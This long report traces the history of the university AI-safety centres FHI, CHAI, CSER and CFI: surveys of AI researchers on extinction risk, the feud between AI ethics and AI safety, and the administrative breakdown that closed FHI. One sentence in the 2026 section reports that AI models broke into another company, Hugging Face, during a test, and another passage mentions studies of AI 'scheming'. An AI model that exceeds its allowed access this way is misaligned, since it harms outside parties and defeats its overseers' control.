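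Universities struggle most with research on the largest models. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that safety work is moving to companies and nonprofits that have more money and can work faster. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI and a former CHAI student, said that academic computer science "is not structured to support" the training of a frontier model, which takes huge numbers of chips and a team of expensive engineers. Companies have both, but a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that communications and legal staff there combed through papers before publication, mostly to judge how the papers would look.

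*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (2026)* argues that universities should take on work that is too speculative or long-term to appeal to shareholders. The original case for all four centers was similar, except that the AI systems now belong to companies.

### The two homes compared

The comparison between FHI and CHAI is an imperfect test of philosophy against computer science because CHAI opened 11 years later, with a famous director and a large grant, when AI was advancing quickly. The two Cambridge centers survived with a humanities institute as their early host, so FHI's closure does not show that a center needs engineers around it. The clearest advantage of computer science was that CHAI's senior staff, students and papers already fitted the department's work.

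| | Philosophy: FHI | Computer science: CHAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Very hard to appoint senior people from other disciplines; hiring freeze from 2020 | Founding investigators already had faculty posts | Sandberg; Open Philanthropy |
| Output | Books, journal papers and policy reports; later also AI conference papers | Mostly AI conference papers, plus books and some policy work | Sandberg; Russell |
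| Students | From 2018, scholarships for doctoral students across Oxford | About 25 doctoral students by 2020 | Sandberg; Russell |
| Critics | AI practitioners who doubted there was any real science in AI safety | Researchers who challenged the assumptions of its models | Sandberg; Carey |
| Survival | Closed in 2024 | Still open | Sandberg; CHAI |

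## How other researchers received the centers

The people who found faults in CHAI's models mostly worked on AI safety themselves. Most AI researchers did not work on safety, and the evidence of their views comes from a panel, an open letter and a series of polls. These were about the danger from AI, not the centers. They show how researchers received the centers' main idea, but a researcher could accept that idea and still think little of the people at Oxford who promoted it.

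### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked a group of prominent colleagues to consider the long-term future of AI. FHI was then three years old. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman. They corresponded for several months and met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009.

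Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI systems on a large scale. The subgroup that considered these fears wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. It thought novelists and futurists gave these outcomes too much attention, and that shorter-term problems deserved it more.

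The panel had reasons to be relaxed. AI researchers called their field's progress somewhat disappointing. Biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 because they had just learned to modify genes, and Horvitz and Selman stressed that nothing so urgent was happening in AI. Their report mentions Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of a technological singularity, and Isaac Asimov's robot stories, but not Bostrom or FHI. AI researchers apparently still associated long-term AI risk with popular futurism.

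This is the best evidence of what AI researchers thought before the centers did much work on AI, but the participants were invited colleagues, and the co-chairs gave no count of who agreed with what. At least one member, David McAllester, may have dissented. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists him among researchers who had voiced concern. He thought it inevitable that machines would learn to design better versions of themselves, though he may have come to that view later.

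The panel also agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Selman and another participant, Michael Wellman, became founding investigators of CHAI seven years later.

### The Puerto Rico letter

The Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 brought AI researchers together with people worried about catastrophe. Horvitz and Selman both signed the resulting open letter, a call for more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial".

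The letter was easy to sign because it did not mention extinction. The research priorities attached to it ranged from legal liability for self-driving cars to the control of machines more capable than people, and a signatory might have cared only about the cars. The 2009 panel had already favored research on verifying what AI systems do, so its members did not have to change their position much to sign. Signing a letter alongside Bostrom was new, though. Six years earlier, AI researchers had discussed how to reassure a public frightened by futurists.

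The letter also came before two of the four centers, CFI and CHAI, which opened in 2016. By then, prominent AI researchers had said publicly that safety deserved more work, which probably made both centers easier to propose.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply from Berkeley

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and had been on the 2009 panel, thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had alarmed people unnecessarily. In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous poll on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honored for a long record of important work. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the poll quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and had one question, about when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied.

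| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. The poll could not support this, because he had asked the Fellows when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

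Dafoe and Russell made this objection in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Etzioni had counted him among those who saw no threat. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Dafoe and Russell replied that by this logic people should also ignore climate change. They suggested Etzioni could just as well have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

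Dafoe and Russell also cited an earlier poll in which Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the effects of human-level AI. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that it would be bad on balance or an existential catastrophe. This was at least the right kind of question, but it combined two very different outcomes, and only 29 of the 100 had answered. Both men also had an interest in the matter, as Russell had just opened CHAI and FHI announced the article as the work of Dafoe, one of its research associates.

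Etzioni's original article quoted an unnamed AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. In a published response to Dafoe and Russell, Etzioni said that he had apologized to Bostrom and that Bostrom had accepted. The remark suggests that at least one senior researcher held Bostrom in contempt, which a question about dates would not have revealed. Etzioni's own view was milder. He told the online magazine Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 to 100 years, so he disagreed with FHI mainly about urgency.

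### Four surveys by AI Impacts

The longest record of opinion comes from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. The group is connected to one of the centers, since Grace, Owain Evans of FHI and others started the project that became AI Impacts, as Ough reports. Grace first surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and has surveyed them three times since. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the questions stayed nearly identical over the first three rounds, so readers can compare the answers.

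In 2016, Grace and her co-authors contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, their paper on the survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey from October 2023, with answers from 2,778 researchers, now drawn from six publication venues. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of human power. Among the 1,321 people who received this wording, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The journal version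 of *Thousands of AI Authors*, by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, adds that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the method and the main results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, of which it kept 1,580. It again asked about extinction or disempowerment, and also about when machines would reach what it calls high-level machine intelligence, the ability to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

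| Survey taken | Researchers | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | Different wording | Portfolio for the date |
| 2022 | About 700 | 17% | 2059 | 5% | AI Impacts; Portfolio |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% | Grace and colleagues; Portfolio |
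| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% | Portfolio |

The median estimate of the risk doubled between the last two surveys, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median can double when a few people near the middle choose the next round number up. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of the worst outcomes and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

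The low response rate is a more serious problem. When Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, presented the third survey on a discussion forum, a reader called lilly objected that researchers who were not worried about AI might never have opened the survey. For illustration, suppose that 51% of the 10% who replied in 2024 saw at least a 10% risk, but only 20% of the other 90% would have said the same. The share among everyone AI Impacts contacted would then be 0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 20%, or about 23%.

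Nobody knows the figure for the people who did not reply. Other biases may skew the results in the opposite direction, since researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to and were probably underrepresented. The response rate has also fallen in every round, so some of the apparent change over time could come from a change in who answers.

The wording also greatly affects the answers. In 2024, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to automate every occupation. They gave a 50% chance of this by 2098, 56 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. The two definitions differ, but not enough to explain a gap of half a century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record on this question, so nobody can check how good their forecasts are.

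The surveys are evidence of how other researchers received the concern about AI risk, but they can't establish how likely a catastrophe is. In every round, a substantial number of published AI researchers gave a probability of human extinction from AI, typically several percent. Even if many of those invited did not respond, the view that AI might cause human extinction was no longer confined to outsiders.

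### Philosophers, and a community with its own rules

There is less evidence from outside AI. Ough's report that Oxford's philosophers thought little of FHI rests largely on the impression of one academic in another department. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which shared FHI's last building, similarly told him that the university and the faculty had rarely shown much interest or pride in effective altruism. This person thought effective altruism might be the biggest success in applied philosophy for a century, so may have expected a lot of praise.

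Philosophers elsewhere judged FHI's work more favorably, at least when they assessed individual papers, though a philosopher could respect the papers and still find the institute irritating. The editors and referees of *Ethics* and *Noûs* accepted articles by Toby Ord and his co-authors that did not depend on any claim about AI.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the people around the centers as sociologists might study any scientific community. They argued that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into one community with its own ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They thought outsiders could not judge the community's claims to knowledge without first understanding how those claims and its moral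 convictions supported each other.

Other academics have complained about the same habits more bluntly. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, told Transformer that academics had been as suspicious of the field as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion." David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal who also worries about human extinction from AI, asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine learning venues. Some answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others said they did not know how to write papers for those venues.

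Researchers who already expect AI to turn against people may read too much into a machine's behavior. Transformer quotes a paper that compares studies of "scheming" in AI systems to research on ape language 50 years ago, when enthusiasts saw more in the apes' signs than was there. A referee from outside the community is more likely to catch such mistakes.

The complaint applies less to the university centers than to the forums and nonprofits. CHAI submitted its papers to the main AI conferences so that outside researchers would review them. But FHI had helped start the blog that LessWrong grew out of, and it freed its staff from much of the pressure to publish in journals. A computer scientist who came across the subject on LessWrong had little reason to distinguish FHI from the website.

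### Present harms and distant ones

Scholars who study the effects of AI on society objected most strongly to the centers' priorities. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) describes two fields with much the same aim. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms from existing systems, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and deepfakes, while AI safety researchers mostly study how to keep control of future systems that rival humanity. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, had assumed that the two names meant roughly the same thing and was surprised to learn that the groups despised each other.

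Many people in AI ethics argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms that were already happening. Häggström quotes the complaint that it "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". Some suspected that companies encouraged such talk for that reason. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee and well-known critic of the industry, called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

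Häggström, a mathematician who openly sympathizes with AI safety, expected the AI safety and AI ethics camps to tell each other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Even if he is right, AI safety has less reason to ask for silence because it already has the attention.

Whether one subject crowds out the other depends on how much total attention grows. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 80 on present harms and 20 on extinction. If extinction's share then rises to half, articles on present harms fall to 50 if the total stays at 100, but rise to 100 if the total doubles. They fall below the original 80 only if the total is less than 160.

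Two preliminary studies that Häggström cites suggest that the total attention and resources for AI safety and AI ethics were growing. Grunewald found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics increased substantially over the rest of 2023 after that spring's publicity about extinction, though the spread of ChatGPT at the same time could explain most of the increase. In an experiment by Friedrich, reading about AI safety first made people more supportive of dealing with problems in AI ethics. Neither study is conclusive, but both are evidence against the confident claim that one field must lose when the other gains.

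University posts and grants are scarcer than newspaper articles. Cambridge could lead only one bid in the Leverhulme contest, so choosing CFI meant passing over every other idea. But CFI was also the center best placed to answer the complaint, because it studied present and future effects together. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at the Cambridge centers, argued for this combined approach in 2019, partly because decisions about technology now can limit people's later choices.

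The two groups sometimes engage with each other. Virginia Dignum, a well-known AI ethicist who had publicly debated the risk of extinction with Häggström, was the associate editor responsible for the 2023 AI Impacts survey when it appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. She was evidently willing to let an ordinary journal publish work on the question, though she did not necessarily agree with the respondents.

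### The dispute with *Nature*

In June 2023, *Nature*, one of the world's most prominent scientific journals, published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called stories about existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and contrasted them with serious discussion of actual risks. They also argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. The editorial was unwelcome to centers that had spent years seeking scientific respectability.

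Price, a former director of CFI, and Connelly, the director of CSER, replied in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They argued that people can worry about present and future risks at once, and that *Nature* had dismissed future risks without the expertise to do so. *Nature* published a letter from them giving this opposing view that October.

Price developed the argument later that month in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). The title adapts his catchphrase "high stakes/low bar", which means that the graver a danger is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. His main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold could make the rubber seals on its boosters fail, but managers overruled them after NASA officials reacted with disdain. NASA's management had put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1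 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put it at about 1 in 100.

Price thought people should dismiss the danger from AI only if its probability was much lower than either figure, and he suggested commercial aviation as a rough guide. There are about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year, so three serious accidents a year would be about one per 12 million flights, which he rounded to one in 10 million. He added that this puts the heavier burden of proof on experts who dismiss the danger.

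*Nature* had invited this criticism. Judging by the passages Price quotes, the editors gave no estimate of the risk and attacked the motives of people who raised it. Companies may well gain from exaggerating the power of their products, but that doesn't answer Russell's call for controls on them.

Still, the aviation figure does not work as a standard for AI. It is a rate per flight, and nothing in AI clearly corresponds to a flight. The limit would mean different things if it applied to each new model, to each year or to the whole future of the technology. Airlines can also count their accidents, but no research could show that the risk from an unbuilt machine is below 1 in 10 million, so on this standard nobody could ever justify dropping the subject.

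Price's advice about experts is also harder to follow than it looks. He recommends listening to them and admits that major AI researchers are on both sides, but then asks readers to be skeptical of those who are "overly dismissive". In the *Challenger* case, engineers who had designed the boosters were warning about a particular part at a particular temperature. AI's designers disagreed with one another, and anyone following Price's rule would trust the more worried side regardless of its arguments.

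Finally, people can agree to take a risk seriously and still disagree about how much attention it should get. An editor could accept that extinction deserves research at Cambridge and still think that ministers with an hour for AI should spend it on biased algorithms. Price recommended covering both and warned against inefficient specialization, but a low bar for taking a danger seriously does not show how to divide the hour. His argument is a better case for having the centers than for giving their subject priority in public debate.

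### The centers or the technology?

AI researchers became more willing to discuss catastrophe while the centers were operating, but AI also improved enormously in those years. In March 2016, the month of Etzioni's poll, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Large language models became impressive after 2020, and ChatGPT brought them to the public in late 2022. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction.

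Some of the timing suggests that the centers influenced other researchers. The Puerto Rico letter came only months after Bostrom's book and a year before AlphaGo's victory, at a time when the most visible advances were in recognizing images and speech. FHI and CSER contributed people, arguments and organization, and the letter would probably have taken a different form without them, although rapid progress in machine learning since 2012 had surely made researchers more receptive.

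The surveys also show that the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from about half in 2016 to 69% in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT. A sudden jump in AI's abilities does not explain this increase well, because the date by which researchers expected high-level machine intelligence moved by only two years over the same period. All four centers were open throughout these years, and Russell was at his most active in making the case. However, the survey's definition of safety research covered much besides extinction, and scandals about biased algorithms could have produced some of the increase.

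The next change fits progress in AI much better. Between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, the expected date fell from 2059 to 2047. The centers had been making their arguments for years by then, whereas ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 were new. Hinton said the new systems had changed his mind too. He had previously thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

Hinton's warning in turn made the subject much more respectable, because nobody could call him an outsider to AI. Rees and Price had lent their reputations to the subject in 2012, but Hinton's mattered far more to people who build neural networks. The centers can hardly take credit for his influence, but they had helped make it possible, by 2023, for anyone newly worried about AI to read *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*, cite technical papers and join an existing field.

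About nine years after CHAI opened, Krueger told Transformer that most academics had considered the field "very fringe" until quite recently. Saphra says that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" with plenty of students. This timing also suggests that the centers were not the main cause of the change, since one would otherwise expect academics to have accepted the field sooner.

Researchers could learn more by comparing places equally exposed to progress in AI but differently exposed to the centers than by comparing dates. Suppose the share of AI faculty who consider long-term risk important had risen from 30% to 60% at Berkeley, and from 25% to 50% at similar departments without a center. Progress would presumably account for the 25-point rise that both shared, and CHAI for at most the other 5 points. This comparison would miss any influence CHAI had on all the departments, for instance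 through Russell's textbook, and would wrongly credit CHAI with persuading people who were already worried and moved to Berkeley because CHAI was there.

AI Impacts could get clearer evidence from an experiment. It could show half of its respondents, chosen at random, a page of Bostrom's or Russell's argument before asking about the risk, and compare their answers with everyone else's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a simpler test at Harvard, which polled an audience before and after an event on the subject. But these people had chosen to come, and few of them were skeptics. Their average estimate of the risk before the event was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers in 2023.

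The centers probably deserve much of the credit for making long-term AI risk a subject that specialists could discuss by 2015, and less for what most AI researchers came to think after 2022, though nobody has the data to measure either contribution.

### Expert disagreement in 2026

Events shifted opinion again in the summer of 2026. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, people who predicted catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. Then in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test, and other developers reported similar incidents. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

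Some of the most alarmed experts now work at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Both specialize in safety, so their views don't indicate average opinion in the field.

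AI Impacts' latest figures come from December 2024 and predate all this. More recent polls asked different questions:

- In late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts in three rounds. If nothing changed, they gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so a very expensive cyberattack would count.
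- In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Only 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.
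- Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes what appears to be the same poll, and reports that more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

A trade publication's poll of 103 people is weak evidence, especially when taken a few weeks after alarming news. Longer interviews show less agreement. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who disagreed about whether AI systems that improve AI would lead to an intelligence explosion at all. Many researchers reject the idea, much as the AAAI panel did in 2009. But ICML, one of the most prestigious machine learning conferences, scheduled a workshop on self-improving AI for 2026.

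AAAI's choice of experts has also changed. In 2024 its president, Francesca Rossi, convened a new panel on the future of AI research, with 24 members and 17 topics, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The membership list in AAAI (2025) includes Horvitz, Selman and Etzioni, who all served on the 2009 panel, and adds Russell, the director of CHAI.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, writes that the question of human extinction has moved from the margins into mainstream debate and that people's estimates still differ widely. In the 2024 survey, about a quarter of respondents put the risk at 25% or more, and nearly half put it below 10%.

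## How administrators treated the centers

Administrators, meaning the heads of faculties and the staff who run grants, payroll and personnel, handled the centers' contracts, rooms and bank accounts. AI researchers could change their minds about long-term AI risk without affecting those arrangements. Administrators had to decide whether a center was worth the trouble of hosting, and few of them needed an opinion on superintelligence to do so.

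### What an administrator has to weigh

A large gift can cost a faculty money. For example, if a foundation gave a center £1 million a year plus 10% for overheads, the faculty would receive £100,000. If the center needed two extra administrators, at £60,000 each, to handle its contracts, visas and invoices, the faculty would lose £20,000 a year, not counting office space. If the foundation paid 40% for overheads instead, the faculty would have £280,000 left after paying the administrators.

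The host university is also the legal employer of a center's staff. In Britain, employees with two years' service can generally claim redundancy pay, and those with four years on successive fixed-term contracts usually become permanent unless the employer can justify keeping them on a fixed term. A center that hires 20 people on a grant can leave its faculty responsible for them when the grant runs out.

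Universities have rules on travel, data and purchasing partly because they pay when something goes wrong, though the rules look petty to a researcher in a hurry. A center can also embarrass its university or bring it credit. In Britain, some of that credit brings public funding through the national research assessment, the Research Excellence Framework (REF).

### Cambridge takes credit for CSER

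In the 2021 REF, departments submitted publications and a small number of "impact case studies", which described how their research had changed something outside academia. The case studies counted for 25% of a department's overall result. If a department submitted three, each counted for about 8%, so the department had good reason to pick its strongest.

Cambridge made CSER the subject of one of its philosophy case studies, titled "Existential Risk: Building a Field and Influencing Policy". Besides the Vatican meeting on climate and the report on malicious uses of AI, the submission relied heavily on CSER's work in the British parliament. A 2018 paper by Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student, and co-authors recommended an all-party parliamentary group (an informal club of MPs and peers with a shared interest) for future generations. CSER researchers set one up with politicians from several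 parties, and the center ran its secretariat for the first year. The group's coordinator testified that it would not exist without CSER's research. Lord Bird, later its co-chair, said the same about his campaign for a Future Generations Bill.

Only a few steps separate the paper from the event, and each can be traced. But CSER's researchers were carrying out their own center's recommendation, so the episode is better evidence that they could organize politicians than that the paper persuaded anyone. The bill was also only a draft.

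Some of the other claims are weaker. Cambridge said that CSER had significantly influenced the European Commission's white paper on AI, but the supporting document it listed was a copy of the advice CSER had sent, which proves only that CSER gave advice. Cambridge also credited CSER with inspiring the Finnish government to commission a report on existential risk and diplomacy. Sandberg lists the same report among FHI's achievements and says it came from a workshop that Finland's foreign ministry organized with the Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Both centers may have helped, since people moved easily between them, but neither account mentions the other center's role.

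The REF publishes a profile of each department's results but not the grades for individual case studies, so nobody outside the assessment can tell what the judges thought of this.

Submitting the case study is still good evidence of acceptance. CRASSH was CSER's host, so the philosophers were under no obligation to adopt the center's work, and they had to describe it somewhat loosely to do so. The submission attributes all the impact it describes to research by "CSER philosophers", although Partha Dasgupta, who supplied the Vatican example, is an economist. Cambridge also stated that all six cited works were peer-reviewed, but listed the AI report only as a preprint. The summary openly credits CSER's "research and lobbying activity". A department embarrassed by the center would have had plenty of excuses to submit something else.

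But the case study did not commit Cambridge to keeping the center. Oxford's philosophers had submitted FHI's work in the 2014 assessment, and FHI still closed ten years later. A university keeps the credit for the impact of research done there even after the researchers leave, so a faculty can close a center and still claim its impact.

### CSER and CFI inside Cambridge by 2026

The submission's staff list suggests that CSER was able to keep researchers. It names six who arrived between 2015 and 2017, five of whom were still at Cambridge in 2021. Shahar Avin, Catherine Rhodes and Simon Beard had become senior research associates. Cambridge listed people whose work had produced results, so the list may omit people who left early without any. Still, several researchers on existential risk stayed for four or five years at a center that started with a donor's gift and no secure posts.

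CSER and CFI have since moved closer to the university's permanent structure. CRASSH, an institute with its own purposes, first hosted CSER. CSER now belongs, with CFI, to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which exists for this kind of work. Administrators now deal with one body instead of two, and a center inside it does not have to find a new host whenever a grant ends. The arrangement might also let the university merge or shrink a center with less fuss than closing it would cause. CFI's Leverhulme money is running out, so the next few years will show how much of the institute Cambridge is willing to fund itself.

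### How FHI fell out with its faculty

Oxford tolerated FHI easily enough while it was small. The trouble in those years was fixable, if Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's recollection is right. When he arrived in 2011, FHI's staff saw the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who thwarted everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh started meeting the administrator once a month to go through the institute's plans. Nearly all of them turned out to be possible, though sometimes only through a procedure that FHI had been ignoring, which had given the administrator a lot of extra work. The administrator later worked on Easter Monday to sort out a visa for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

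This account comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh and reflects well on him, but it is specific and believable. It suggests that a monthly conversation could help where arguing about Oxford's rigidity could not. He doubted that such conversations would have worked later, when both sides had been annoyed for years.

FHI then grew from a director and three salaried researchers to around 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. Much of the growth came from its AI governance team and the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to explore. Each of them needed a contract, and many had only just begun their careers. FHI had deliberately held few planning meetings and given little weight to process. Sandberg concedes that an informal structure cannot survive such growth and that FHI "somewhat failed" to replace it gracefully.

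An administrator at FHI jokingly invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it took to get one small grant into FHI's account within the faculty after the funder and the university had both approved it. At five minutes an email, this comes to almost 26 hours, or more than three working days. There seems to be no good reason for this much work, and it presumably burdened people in the faculty too, since they had to deal with many of the same emails.

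Ough reports that the faculty criticized FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of the university's Outlook accounts and for traveling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty ended up paying the monthly charges. None of these lapses is serious, but an administrator who deals with one every week will start to view the next request with suspicion.

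Several FHI staff told Ough that relations got worse after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson did not comment, so only one side has described the change. FHI's largest grant also came that year, and much of it was meant for hiring, which would have meant extra work for any chair.

The harm to research became clearest during the pandemic. In 2020 Jan Kulveit of FHI led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19. He wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a second wave, and a philanthropist was willing to pay. But some of the money would have gone to software engineers outside the university. The approval process was built for ordinary grants, and accepting the money in time proved too difficult, so the expansion never happened.

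### The freeze of 2020

In late 2020 Oxford stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. Every former staff member who spoke to Ough believed these measures were meant to throttle FHI's work.

The hiring freeze was aimed at FHI, although some outsiders assumed it was part of a general freeze, since many universities stopped hiring when the pandemic began. A former employee who joined in October 2021 rejected that explanation, pointing out that the Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, kept recruiting long after FHI could not. FHI's program for young scholars had tried to recruit a new group in January 2021 and failed. According to Ough, negotiation occasionally eased the freeze, which may explain how anyone joined in October 2021.

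A hiring freeze aimed at one institute is not necessarily malicious. Even Sandberg accepts that the faculty had limited capacity to process new contracts. If it had also lost patience with the institute, it might have stopped hiring for both reasons. A shortage of staff is a weaker explanation for the ban on fundraising, because a center can raise money now and hire later. But for the faculty, each new grant meant helping to keep promises to a donor.

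The conflict soon led the AI governance team to leave the university, in 2021. During the conflict, FHI also appealed to the vice-chancellor through Open Philanthropy. Whatever the merits of the case, a university can hardly let an outside donor decide how its departments are organized, and the appeal gave the faculty a new grievance.

In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the scholars' program, resigned in a letter to Bostrom that he also shared with staff and some allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with Oxford, and that the institute had suffered as a result. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

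The letter is the best evidence for the critics of FHI's management, because Cotton-Barratt wrote it at the time, as a friend of the institute, and did not mean for the faculty to read it. It must also have confirmed whatever the faculty already thought. According to the former employee, the faculty formally reviewed FHI in early 2022, but he never heard the result.

Tanya Singh, who ran much of FHI's administration and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left that June. By then FHI had as few staff as when she arrived in 2017. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator on secondment, who covered a fraction of her hours. FHI's staff admired sacrifices like hers, and Bostrom called them heroic. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it had been a mistake to praise people for working so hard instead of fixing the dysfunction that made it necessary.

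### The email and the collapse of FTX

People who first heard of FHI through its scandals often assume that the scandals closed it. The order of events does not fit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Freeze on FHI's hiring |
| 2021 | The AI governance team leaves Oxford; Cotton-Barratt resigns in August |
| Early 2022 | The faculty reviews FHI |
| Late 2022 | FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapses |
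| January 2023 | Bostrom publishes his 1996 email with an apology; Oxford suspends him |
| August 2023 | Oxford clears Bostrom, who returns to work |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the remaining contracts |
| April 16, 2024 | FHI closes |

The freeze came about two years before either scandal, so neither can have caused it. FHI had already lost many of its staff by the time of the email scandal. The scandals could have influenced the faculty's decision on the remaining contracts, which it made within a year of Bostrom's suspension.

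Bostrom asked the university whether the email had played any part in the closure and, by his account, it said no. Oxford has not contradicted him. This is some evidence that the email played no part, but the university had just cleared Bostrom and would have been unwise to give any other answer. The email could also have harmed FHI without anyone citing it as a reason for the closure. For seven months it occupied the only person entitled to negotiate for FHI, and it made the institute less attractive to any department that was considering taking it in.

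The student newspaper, Cherwell, gave the scandals more prominence than the chronology justifies. The headline of *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* quotes Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of the institute, and the article goes on to describe the email and Bankman-Fried's arrest. It doesn't connect either of them to the decision, but it does show what an administrator concerned about Oxford's reputation would have been reading.

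### How the institute closed

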